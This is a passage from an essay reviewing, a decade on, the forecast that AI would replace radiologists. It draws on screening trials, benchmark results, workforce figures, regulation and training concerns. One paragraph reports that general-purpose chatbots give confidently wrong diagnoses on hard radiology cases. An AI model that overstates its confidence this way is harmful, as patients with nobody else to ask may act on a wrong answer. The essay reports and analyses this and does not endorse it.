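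Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that most of the additional cancers were small invasive ones that had not reached the lymph nodes, the kind one hopes to catch early. Kristina Lång, who led the trial, wants further screening rounds with the same women, which should show how many of the extra cancers were simply found earlier.

MASAI's results are much better than anything from the era of fixed rules, at least with the fairly experienced radiologists and single product in the trial. They are only indirect evidence for Hinton's forecast, because a radiologist still read every mammogram. Jessie Gommers, the first author, said in ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) that the study does not support replacing health professionals. The software's only independent task was to choose which women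 needed a second reader, and it seems to have chosen well.

*Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026) describes a study in which Norwegian researchers used 30,724 stored examinations to estimate what would happen if software read the low-risk ones by itself. If radiologists had read only the examinations that the software classified as high-risk, they would have had about 70% less reading and missed 2.7% of the cancers that screening had found. Whether that is acceptable depends partly on how they would use the time saved. The estimate is also based on old images, and the history of computer-aided detection is a reason to want a trial before relying on it.

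### RADAR and the abdomen

Most radiology software looks for one thing in one kind of scan. Lignelli-Dipple described this weakness to Mukherjee in his article. In 2025, Mousa wrote that every new question still required a new model.

RADAR, published in *Science* on 18 September 2026, is the most serious attempt so far to overcome this. DAMO Academy, the research arm of the Chinese technology company Alibaba, developed it with a hospital of Zhejiang University. It is a single program that checks abdominal CT scans for 146 findings in 18 anatomical structures.

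The developers used reports that radiologists had already written, because marking hundreds of thousands of scans by hand for so many findings would have taken far too long. Their summary, *RADAR*, gives the total as more than 400,000 CT examinations. The program first learned to locate each organ in the scan, then to match that part of the image with the sentences about it in the report. Dividing the scans this way produced 15 million pairs of image and text, and meant the program didn't have to pick out a small lesion in the pancreas from everything else in the abdomen.

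Twenty-six radiologists from 14 institutions read the scans of 300 patients for comparison with RADAR. On average, RADAR performed better than 23 of them, and the three who did slightly better were all senior, according to *首个专家级通用医疗影像AI登上《科学》* (2026), a report by the Chinese news outlet 澎湃新闻. On nearly 40,000 examinations from routine practice, RADAR's average area under the curve was 0.913. When the radiologists read with RADAR's help, their sensitivity rose by about 10% and they spent 30.7% less time on each case.

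This is close to what Hinton forecast, but for one region of the body and one type of scan. The people who built the program also ran the test, using a fixed set of cases. Radiologists at work know the patient's symptoms, history and blood results, and RADAR's advantage might shrink if those in the test had known them too. It is also unclear how well a doctor's score in such a test predicts accuracy in daily practice. Mousa cites a study of 27 doctors who read mammograms, in which accuracy on a standard set of films had essentially no correlation with accuracy on real patients. That uncertainty applies as much to the three radiologists RADAR didn't beat as to the 23 it did. Alibaba has released the program's code and weights, so hospitals elsewhere can now check the results on their own patients.

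Software can also draft the whole report for a radiologist to correct. Imaging Technology News' *New Study Examines Radiologist Interpretation Quality With First Read AI* (2026) describes a preliminary study by Aidoc, the company that makes the drafting program. Specialists reviewed more than 20,000 reports without knowing which ones the program had drafted. They found disagreements likely to matter clinically in 2.4% of CT reports written with the program and 4.4% of those written without it. For chest X-rays, the figures were 3.3% and 4.8%.

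The blinding is a strength. But the comparison depends heavily on how cases ended up in each group, because radiologists who used the drafts mainly for simpler scans would also have had fewer disagreements. Like MASAI, the study compares radiologists who have software with radiologists who don't.

### General-purpose models on hard cases

Patients and trainee radiologists now also show scans to general-purpose AI models, the kind behind popular chatbots. *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)*, a September 2025 paper by Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues, tested these models on difficult cases. The researchers collected 50 X-rays, CT scans and MRI scans, each with one clear diagnosis that an expert could make from the image alone. Four radiologists, four trainees and five models named the disease in each, with half a point for a partly correct answer. The researchers reported that the radiologists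 scored 83%, the trainees 45% and the best model, GPT-5, 30%.

Two months later the same group tested Google's new Gemini 3.0 Pro on the same unpublished cases. Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues (2025) reported in *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* that it scored 51% through the ordinary web interface and averaged 57% over three runs through the programming interface. In a case of appendicitis that earlier models had failed to recognise, it located the inflamed appendix and ruled out the likely alternatives.

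Gemini may not have outscored the trainees, because their reported overall score of 45% is inconsistent with the detailed results. Datta and colleagues break down the trainees' scores by type of scan and by part of the body, and every figure is between 52% and 59%, so they can't average 45%. If the trainees' true score is around 56%, Gemini had roughly matched them. The rise from 30% to more than 50% in a few months is impressive either way.

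The 2026 version has 200 cases and now scores each answer using a confidence rating. A correct diagnosis given with high confidence earns full points, an equally confident wrong one loses as many, and "I don't know" scores zero. Radiologists scored 988.7 out of 2,000. The best of 16 models, Claude Fable 5, scored 758, according to The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*. On accuracy alone, Gemini 3 Pro came first among the models and was nearly level with the experts, so most of the remaining gap between models and radiologists on this test comes from confident mistakes. Several models would have scored much better by answering "I don't know" more often. Some models built specially for medicine did badly because they attempted nearly every case.

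These are unusually hard cases, and even the experts got less than half the points. A model that fails on them might still diagnose a routine broken wrist. But diagnosing rare and subtle disease is a large part of a specialist's job, and a confident wrong answer is especially dangerous to a patient who has nobody else to ask.

Companies have released newer models since, but general progress has not carried over evenly to medical images. *A 10-year-old CNN outperforms frontier LLMs for skin cancer diagnosis* (Lynch, 2026) tested GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 in October 2026 on pictures of 200 biopsied skin lesions, with six possible diagnoses. Each model was right about 42% of the time. A copy of Inception v3, the network the Stanford team started from in 2017, was right 62% of the time after about twenty minutes of extra training on skin images. The test used skin photographs rather than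 scans, but the result suggests that a small program trained on the right examples can still beat a far larger one.

### Where the forecast holds

Hinton was right about single findings on common types of scan, at least in tests, and he was right about pneumonia within a year. For prostate MRI, it is more accurate to say that software is as good as radiologists than that it is better. In breast screening, software can take over much of the second radiologist's work. That is less than he forecast, but the evidence for it is far better. On abdominal CT, a program does better than most radiologists under test conditions, and reaching that level took the full ten years.

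The forecast does not hold across the full range of scans that radiologists read. Mousa reports that stroke, breast cancer and lung cancer account for about 60% of radiology models but only a minority of the imaging done in the United States. Few products cover the spine, thyroid or blood vessels. Ultrasound is especially difficult because operators take the images from many angles, with no standard views.

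Much of this follows from Hinton's own principle, which applied only to problems with a lot of data. RADAR had 400,000 scans and their reports. Nobody has anything like that for a disease that a large hospital sees twice a year, and Hinton's five-year deadline didn't account for how many such diseases there are.

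## Why radiologists are still trained and in demand

American hospitals kept training radiologists, against Hinton's advice. Doctors become radiologists through a residency, the years of supervised hospital training after medical school. In 2025, residency programmes offered a record 1,208 places in diagnostic radiology, as Mousa reports. In 2026 they offered 1,239 and filled 98% of them, according to results in AuntMinnie (2026). Radiology Business' *Match Day 2026* (2026) gives a total of 1,478, up 5% in a year, but that includes interventional radiology, whose specialists use live images to guide procedures such as unblocking an artery.

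The number of working radiologists has grown more slowly, and estimates differ. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete*, quotes the economist Christoph Herpfer, who puts the growth over the past ten years at about 10%. The American College of Radiology found 17.3% between 2014 and 2023. A Yale group counted 34,328 practising radiologists in 2010 and 38,306 in 2022, a rise of 12%, according to AuntMinnie's *Radiologist pipeline trails increase in training positions*. The population grew too, so the number per 100,000 people rose only from 11.1 to 11.5. Herpfer says "the exact opposite" of Hinton's prediction has happened, and the number of radiologists has indeed risen, but mostly in line with the population.

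Demand has grown faster, which has raised pay. In a survey of full-time physicians by Medscape, a medical news site, radiologists earned an average of $571,000 in 2025, 9% more than the year before. AuntMinnie's *Interventional radiology tops compensation growth in 2025* gives a figure of $609,684 from a survey by Doximity, a network for doctors. In May 2026 the recruiting platform RadBoard counted 7,469 open job postings, 1,470 of them more than 60 days old. The number of unfilled jobs is probably lower, because employers and recruiters may advertise the same job separately.

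The Association of Program Directors in Radiology reports that the number of applicants for diagnostic radiology fell by 15.5% between 2023 and 2026, while the number for all specialties fell by about 2%. Tonie Reincke, a radiologist in Texas, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that fear of AI may put students off. That seems plausible, though the figures don't include applicants' reasons. There are still about five applicants for every three places.

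The ACR's research institute expects the shortage to last for decades. *Projected US Radiologist Supply, 2025 to 2055* (Christensen, Parikh and colleagues, 2025) projects that the number of radiologists will grow from 37,482 in 2023 by 25.7% by 2055 if the number of residency places stays fixed, or by 40.3% if it keeps growing. A companion study projects 16.9% to 26.9% more imaging, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *No end in sight for radiologist shortage*. With a fixed number of places, supply and demand would grow at about the same rate, so the shortage would remain.

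The projection is a poor guide to what AI will do. Christensen and colleagues estimate supply from past residency places and departures, and the demand study assumes that people of a given age will keep having as many scans as they do now. Neither calculation includes a change in how many scans one radiologist can read, which is what Hinton was talking about.

### Britain's shortage

Britain pays for health care very differently but is also short of radiologists. The Royal College of Radiologists' *Clinical Radiology Census 2025*, answered by every radiology department in the health service, reports a 32% shortfall of consultants (fully trained specialists), or 2,313 full-time posts. Between 2024 and 2025, the number of consultants rose by 4.3%, while complex scans, such as CT and MRI, rose by 9%. Eleven doctors now compete for each training place, up from four in 2013.

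The 32% is the College's estimate of how many more doctors safe care would require, and the College represents those doctors. It doesn't mean that hospitals are trying to hire 2,313 people, and 38% of departments had a recruitment freeze in 2025 because money was short. But the health service's spending is stronger evidence of demand than the College's estimate. That year it spent £362 million on overtime, temporary doctors and outside companies to get its scans read, enough for about 3,000 consultants' salaries.

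### Reading is only part of the job

The most common explanation is that radiologists do much more than read scans. Mousa cites a 2012 study that followed staff radiologists at three hospitals and found that they spent 36% of their time interpreting images. They spent the rest supervising examinations, advising other doctors, teaching, and checking whether colleagues had ordered the right scan. In the British census, radiologists spent 48% of their time interpreting images and another 16% in meetings where specialists from several fields discuss a patient.

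This limits how many radiologists software could replace, but the number could still be large. If software did all the reading and the other work stayed the same, 64 radiologists could do what 100 do now, or 52 on the British figures. Herpfer expects doctors to fill the freed hours with their other tasks instead. Some would, since 92% of the British heads of department say they lack time to improve their services. It is unclear whether hospitals would pay for those hours.

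The average also doesn't reflect radiologists who do little except read scans, the group Hinton's forecast fits best. A reader commenting on Mousa's article pointed out that many now work entirely from home, with almost no contact with patients and not much with other doctors, and that a study of hospital staff would have left them out. In Britain, 654 consultant radiologists, about 10% of the total, work mostly for companies that read scans remotely, more than double the number five years ago.

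For their book *Prediction Machines*, the economist Joshua Gans and his co-authors listed five roles that would remain for people, including choosing which image to take and overruling the machine when the doctor has information the machine lacks. Gans recalls that they did not assume radiologists would fill these roles. Other specialists might, or a new job might combine radiology with the study of tissue samples.

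### Cheaper reading and more scans

If reading a scan becomes quicker and cheaper, doctors may order more of them. Suppose software cuts the time per scan by 20% and the number of scans rises by 25%. Total reading time is then unchanged, because 0.8 × 1.25 = 1. Economists call demand elastic when it responds this strongly to a fall in price.

Something similar happened in the early 2000s, when hospitals replaced film with digital images. At Vancouver General Hospital, radiologists' productivity rose by 27% for plain X-rays and 98% for CT within a year. No radiologists lost their jobs, according to Mousa. Between 2000 and 2008, the number of scans per 1,000 insured Americans rose by 60%. Long waits had been one of the drawbacks of ordering a scan. After the switch, an emergency department's typical wait for the X-ray report on a patient it had already sent home fell from 76 hours to 38.

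The number of scans needed to keep all radiologists busy rises steeply as software saves them more time. A 20% saving in time requires 25% more scans, and the 30.7% saving that radiologists made with RADAR in its developers' test would require 44% more. A 50% saving requires twice as many scans, and a 90% saving ten times as many. Demand for scans could plausibly double, as it has in some emergency departments, but it's hard to imagine patients needing ten times as many. Elastic demand therefore protects radiologists' jobs much better when software assists them than when it works alone.

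AI also seems unlikely to have caused much of the recent growth. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that American radiologists' caseloads rose by 25% between 2018 and early 2025. For AI to explain this, it would first have had to make reading faster, and in most departments it seems not to have. In Britain 58% of departments use AI to help interpret images, and nearly three-quarters of those say it has made no difference to their workload. One British radiologist told the College that AI slows down the reading of acute strokes, because its results are often wrong and every one has to be checked. In Imaging Technology News' *Can AI Solve Radiology’s Efficiency Crisis?* (2026), Curtis Langlotz, who directs Stanford's centre for AI in medical imaging, likewise says that somebody has to work out which of detection software's findings are real.

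The extra scans have other good explanations. People over 65, a growing group, have at least twice as many scans as younger adults. Doctors also order scans to protect themselves from lawsuits, or because they are in a hurry. Eric Christensen, who led the supply projection, told Issue Number One, a student newsroom in New York, that a busy emergency doctor may find it easier to "send the patient through the scanner" than to examine them fully. British figures support this. The number of CT scans ordered by emergency departments doubled between 2016/17 and 2023/24, while visits per head stayed level. AI may also have contributed, since software built into scanners lets them take images faster, which leaves radiologists with more to read.

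### Who has to sign the report

Even a program that read every scan perfectly would face legal and financial obstacles in the United States. Medicare and Medicaid, the public insurers for older and poorer people, pay for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final reading, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez. A hospital that let software read these scans alone would lose that payment, even though it would save the radiologist's time.

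The FDA also sets a stricter standard for software that works alone than for software that helps a doctor. The maker of an assistive program must show that it performs as well as products already on the market. The maker of an autonomous program must also prove that it will reject any image it can't handle, such as a blurred one or one from an unusual scanner. Mousa explains that with no doctor looking, a hidden fault could harm thousands of people before anyone noticed.

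Malpractice insurance is another reason radiologists are still in demand. Missed and mistaken diagnoses account for about a third of American malpractice payouts, and patients often sue radiologists. Many insurers now cover only readings that a physician has reviewed, and one, Berkley, offers a policy clause called "Absolute AI Exclusion".

The FDA has cleared IDx-DR to detect diabetic retinopathy, damage to the back of the eye that can blind people with diabetes, without a doctor reviewing the image, but only under strict conditions. The program may examine only adults who have never been diagnosed with retinopathy. It needs two photographs of at least 1,000 by 1,000 pixels, centred on the part of the retina responsible for sharp vision. If glare, a small pupil or poor focus spoils them, it must stop and refer the patient to an eye specialist. Its maker, Digital Diagnostics, carries product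 liability insurance and promises to cover a clinic's losses from a wrong result if the clinic followed the instructions exactly.

Most radiology is very different from the work IDx-DR does. IDx-DR answers one question about one standard kind of photograph, and it can pass any difficult case to a doctor. A company that made the same promise for abdominal CT would take on liability for errors in diagnosing any abdominal condition.

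The reader who raised remote work thought these rules explained why radiologists still have work better than elastic demand did, and warned that professions without such protection, such as programming, should expect a different outcome. I think this is partly right. The rules block the use of AI that would save the most time, and they will matter more as the software improves. But they don't explain why assistive software, which they allow, has so rarely reduced radiologists' workload, and Medicare's payment rule doesn't apply in Britain. The FDA's caution is also partly a response to failures, since programs often do worse at hospitals that didn't supply their training data.

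### Hinton's revisions

Hinton has changed his account twice. In May 2025 he told *The New York Times* that he had spoken too broadly in 2016 and had meant only image analysis. Stempniak's *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner’s prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete* reports that Hinton thought he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. He now expected doctors and AI to read scans together. The Mayo Clinic, which the newspaper visited, had increased its radiology staff by 55% since 2016, to 400, and was using more than 250 AI models, mostly in radiology and cardiology.

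Advice to stop training radiologists has to take their whole job into account, including the work besides image analysis. The forecast is easier to defend because it was about image analysis.

In June 2026 Hinton went further, calling his forecast "a bad prediction" in Big Technology's *He Predicted AI Would Wipe Out Radiologists* (2026). He said he had overlooked elastic demand. He had also misunderstood the job, because his model of a radiologist was a former student who didn't particularly like people and had found a post where he only interpreted scans. Hinton still expects AI to read nearly all scans eventually, with radiologists consulted on a few tricky ones, but says this is happening much more slowly than he predicted. He said he didn't know whether there will be fewer radiologists than today.

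Hinton also said that there were "of the order of a hundred" federally approved AI systems for interpreting scans, which is far too low. Smithsonian magazine's *How A.I. Will Reshape Radiology* reports that by early 2026 the FDA had cleared about 1,400 medical devices that use AI, roughly three-quarters of them (about 1,050) for radiology. Some of these draft reports or sort a doctor's worklist rather than interpret scans, but probably not the nine in ten needed to make Hinton's figure right. The correct figure would have helped his case, though the number of products doesn't show how much anyone uses them.

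Others judge Hinton's forecast more harshly or more kindly than he does. Jeff Chang, a former emergency radiologist who co-founded a company that makes AI for radiology reports, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the idea of full replacement "didn't really make sense to begin with". Smithsonian magazine credits Hinton with foreseeing software that matches or exceeds doctors, whatever he got wrong about jobs. Both can be right, because Chang is talking about the profession and the magazine about the task. Hinton's revised forecast is harder to judge because he no longer gives a date.

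### If hospitals had stopped in 2016

Radiologists train for five or six years, so Hinton's advice to stop training them would have taken effect slowly. If every American programme had admitted its last class in 2016 and let existing trainees finish, the last of them would have qualified in 2021 or 2022, about when his five-year forecast ran out. Until then, the halt in admissions would not have affected the number of qualified radiologists.

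Without new trainees, four or five classes of radiologists would be missing by the end of 2026. APDR lists between 1,099 and 1,146 diagnostic radiology training places a year from 2018 to 2021. If 2017 was similar, the country would have lost about 4,500 to 5,600 radiologists, or 12 to 15% of the number Christensen and colleagues counted in 2023. The number of radiologists would have fallen by roughly 3 to 6% over the past decade instead of growing by about 10%, while caseloads rose by a quarter. Hospitals would also have lost their trainees, who read scans under supervision and numbered 5,630 in 2024.

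The shortfall would then have kept growing. If programmes had reopened in 2027, the first new radiologists would qualify in 2032. By then, ten classes would be missing, or about 11,600 doctors. This assumes that every trainee would have finished and that no extra radiologists came from abroad, so the real loss would have been somewhat smaller.

Training too many radiologists would also have been a mistake, but an easier one to correct, since programmes can cut places in a year and surplus doctors can take on other work. That is a reason to keep training radiologists, even for someone who thinks Hinton may eventually be right. It doesn't settle whether an individual student should enter the field, because radiologists practise for about 35 years on average, and one who starts training now may still be working in the late 2060s.

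### Learning to read beside software

Doctors now in training face a problem Mukherjee raised in 2017, that people who rely on software may never develop diagnostic skill of their own. The most direct evidence that doctors can lose such skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. A 2025 study by Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues compared colonoscopies done without AI before and after four Polish centres introduced AI to point out suspicious growths. Experienced doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of patients before the AI was introduced and 22.4% afterwards.

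The study compared different patients at different times, so something else may have changed as well. It also doesn't show that AI makes colonoscopy worse overall. Smithsonian magazine cites an analysis of 43 trials in which doctors found more polyps with AI than without. Both results can be true, in which case doctors would do better with the software but worse than before when it isn't available.

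Relying on AI may keep trainees from developing skills in the first place, a danger that Wu (2026) calls "never-skilling" in *Training Radiologists in the Age of AI*. An experienced radiologist has seen thousands of normal scans and can tell when a highlighted spot is nothing. A trainee whose software does the hard part from the first day has fewer chances to make mistakes and learn from them. Wu suggests that trainees read each scan alone before seeing the AI's answer, then compare the two.

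Radiologists were supposed to use the old mammography software this way, but the evidence suggests that many did not. A teaching hospital can be stricter by hiding the software's answer until the trainee has entered one. Wu also thinks AI could help by searching thousands of a trainee's past cases for mistakes that no supervisor would have time to spot. These are proposals, and Wu asks for research on whether AI makes trainees more accurate or less independent.

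In Britain, the staff shortage may be harming training more than AI is. About four-fifths of heads of department say the shortage is hurting training, and one radiologist told the College they had given up teaching because they lacked time. More than half of the heads also worry that sending scans to outside companies leaves trainees with fewer to practise on, perhaps because the simpler ones go first. Software that took over the simple scans could have the same effect.
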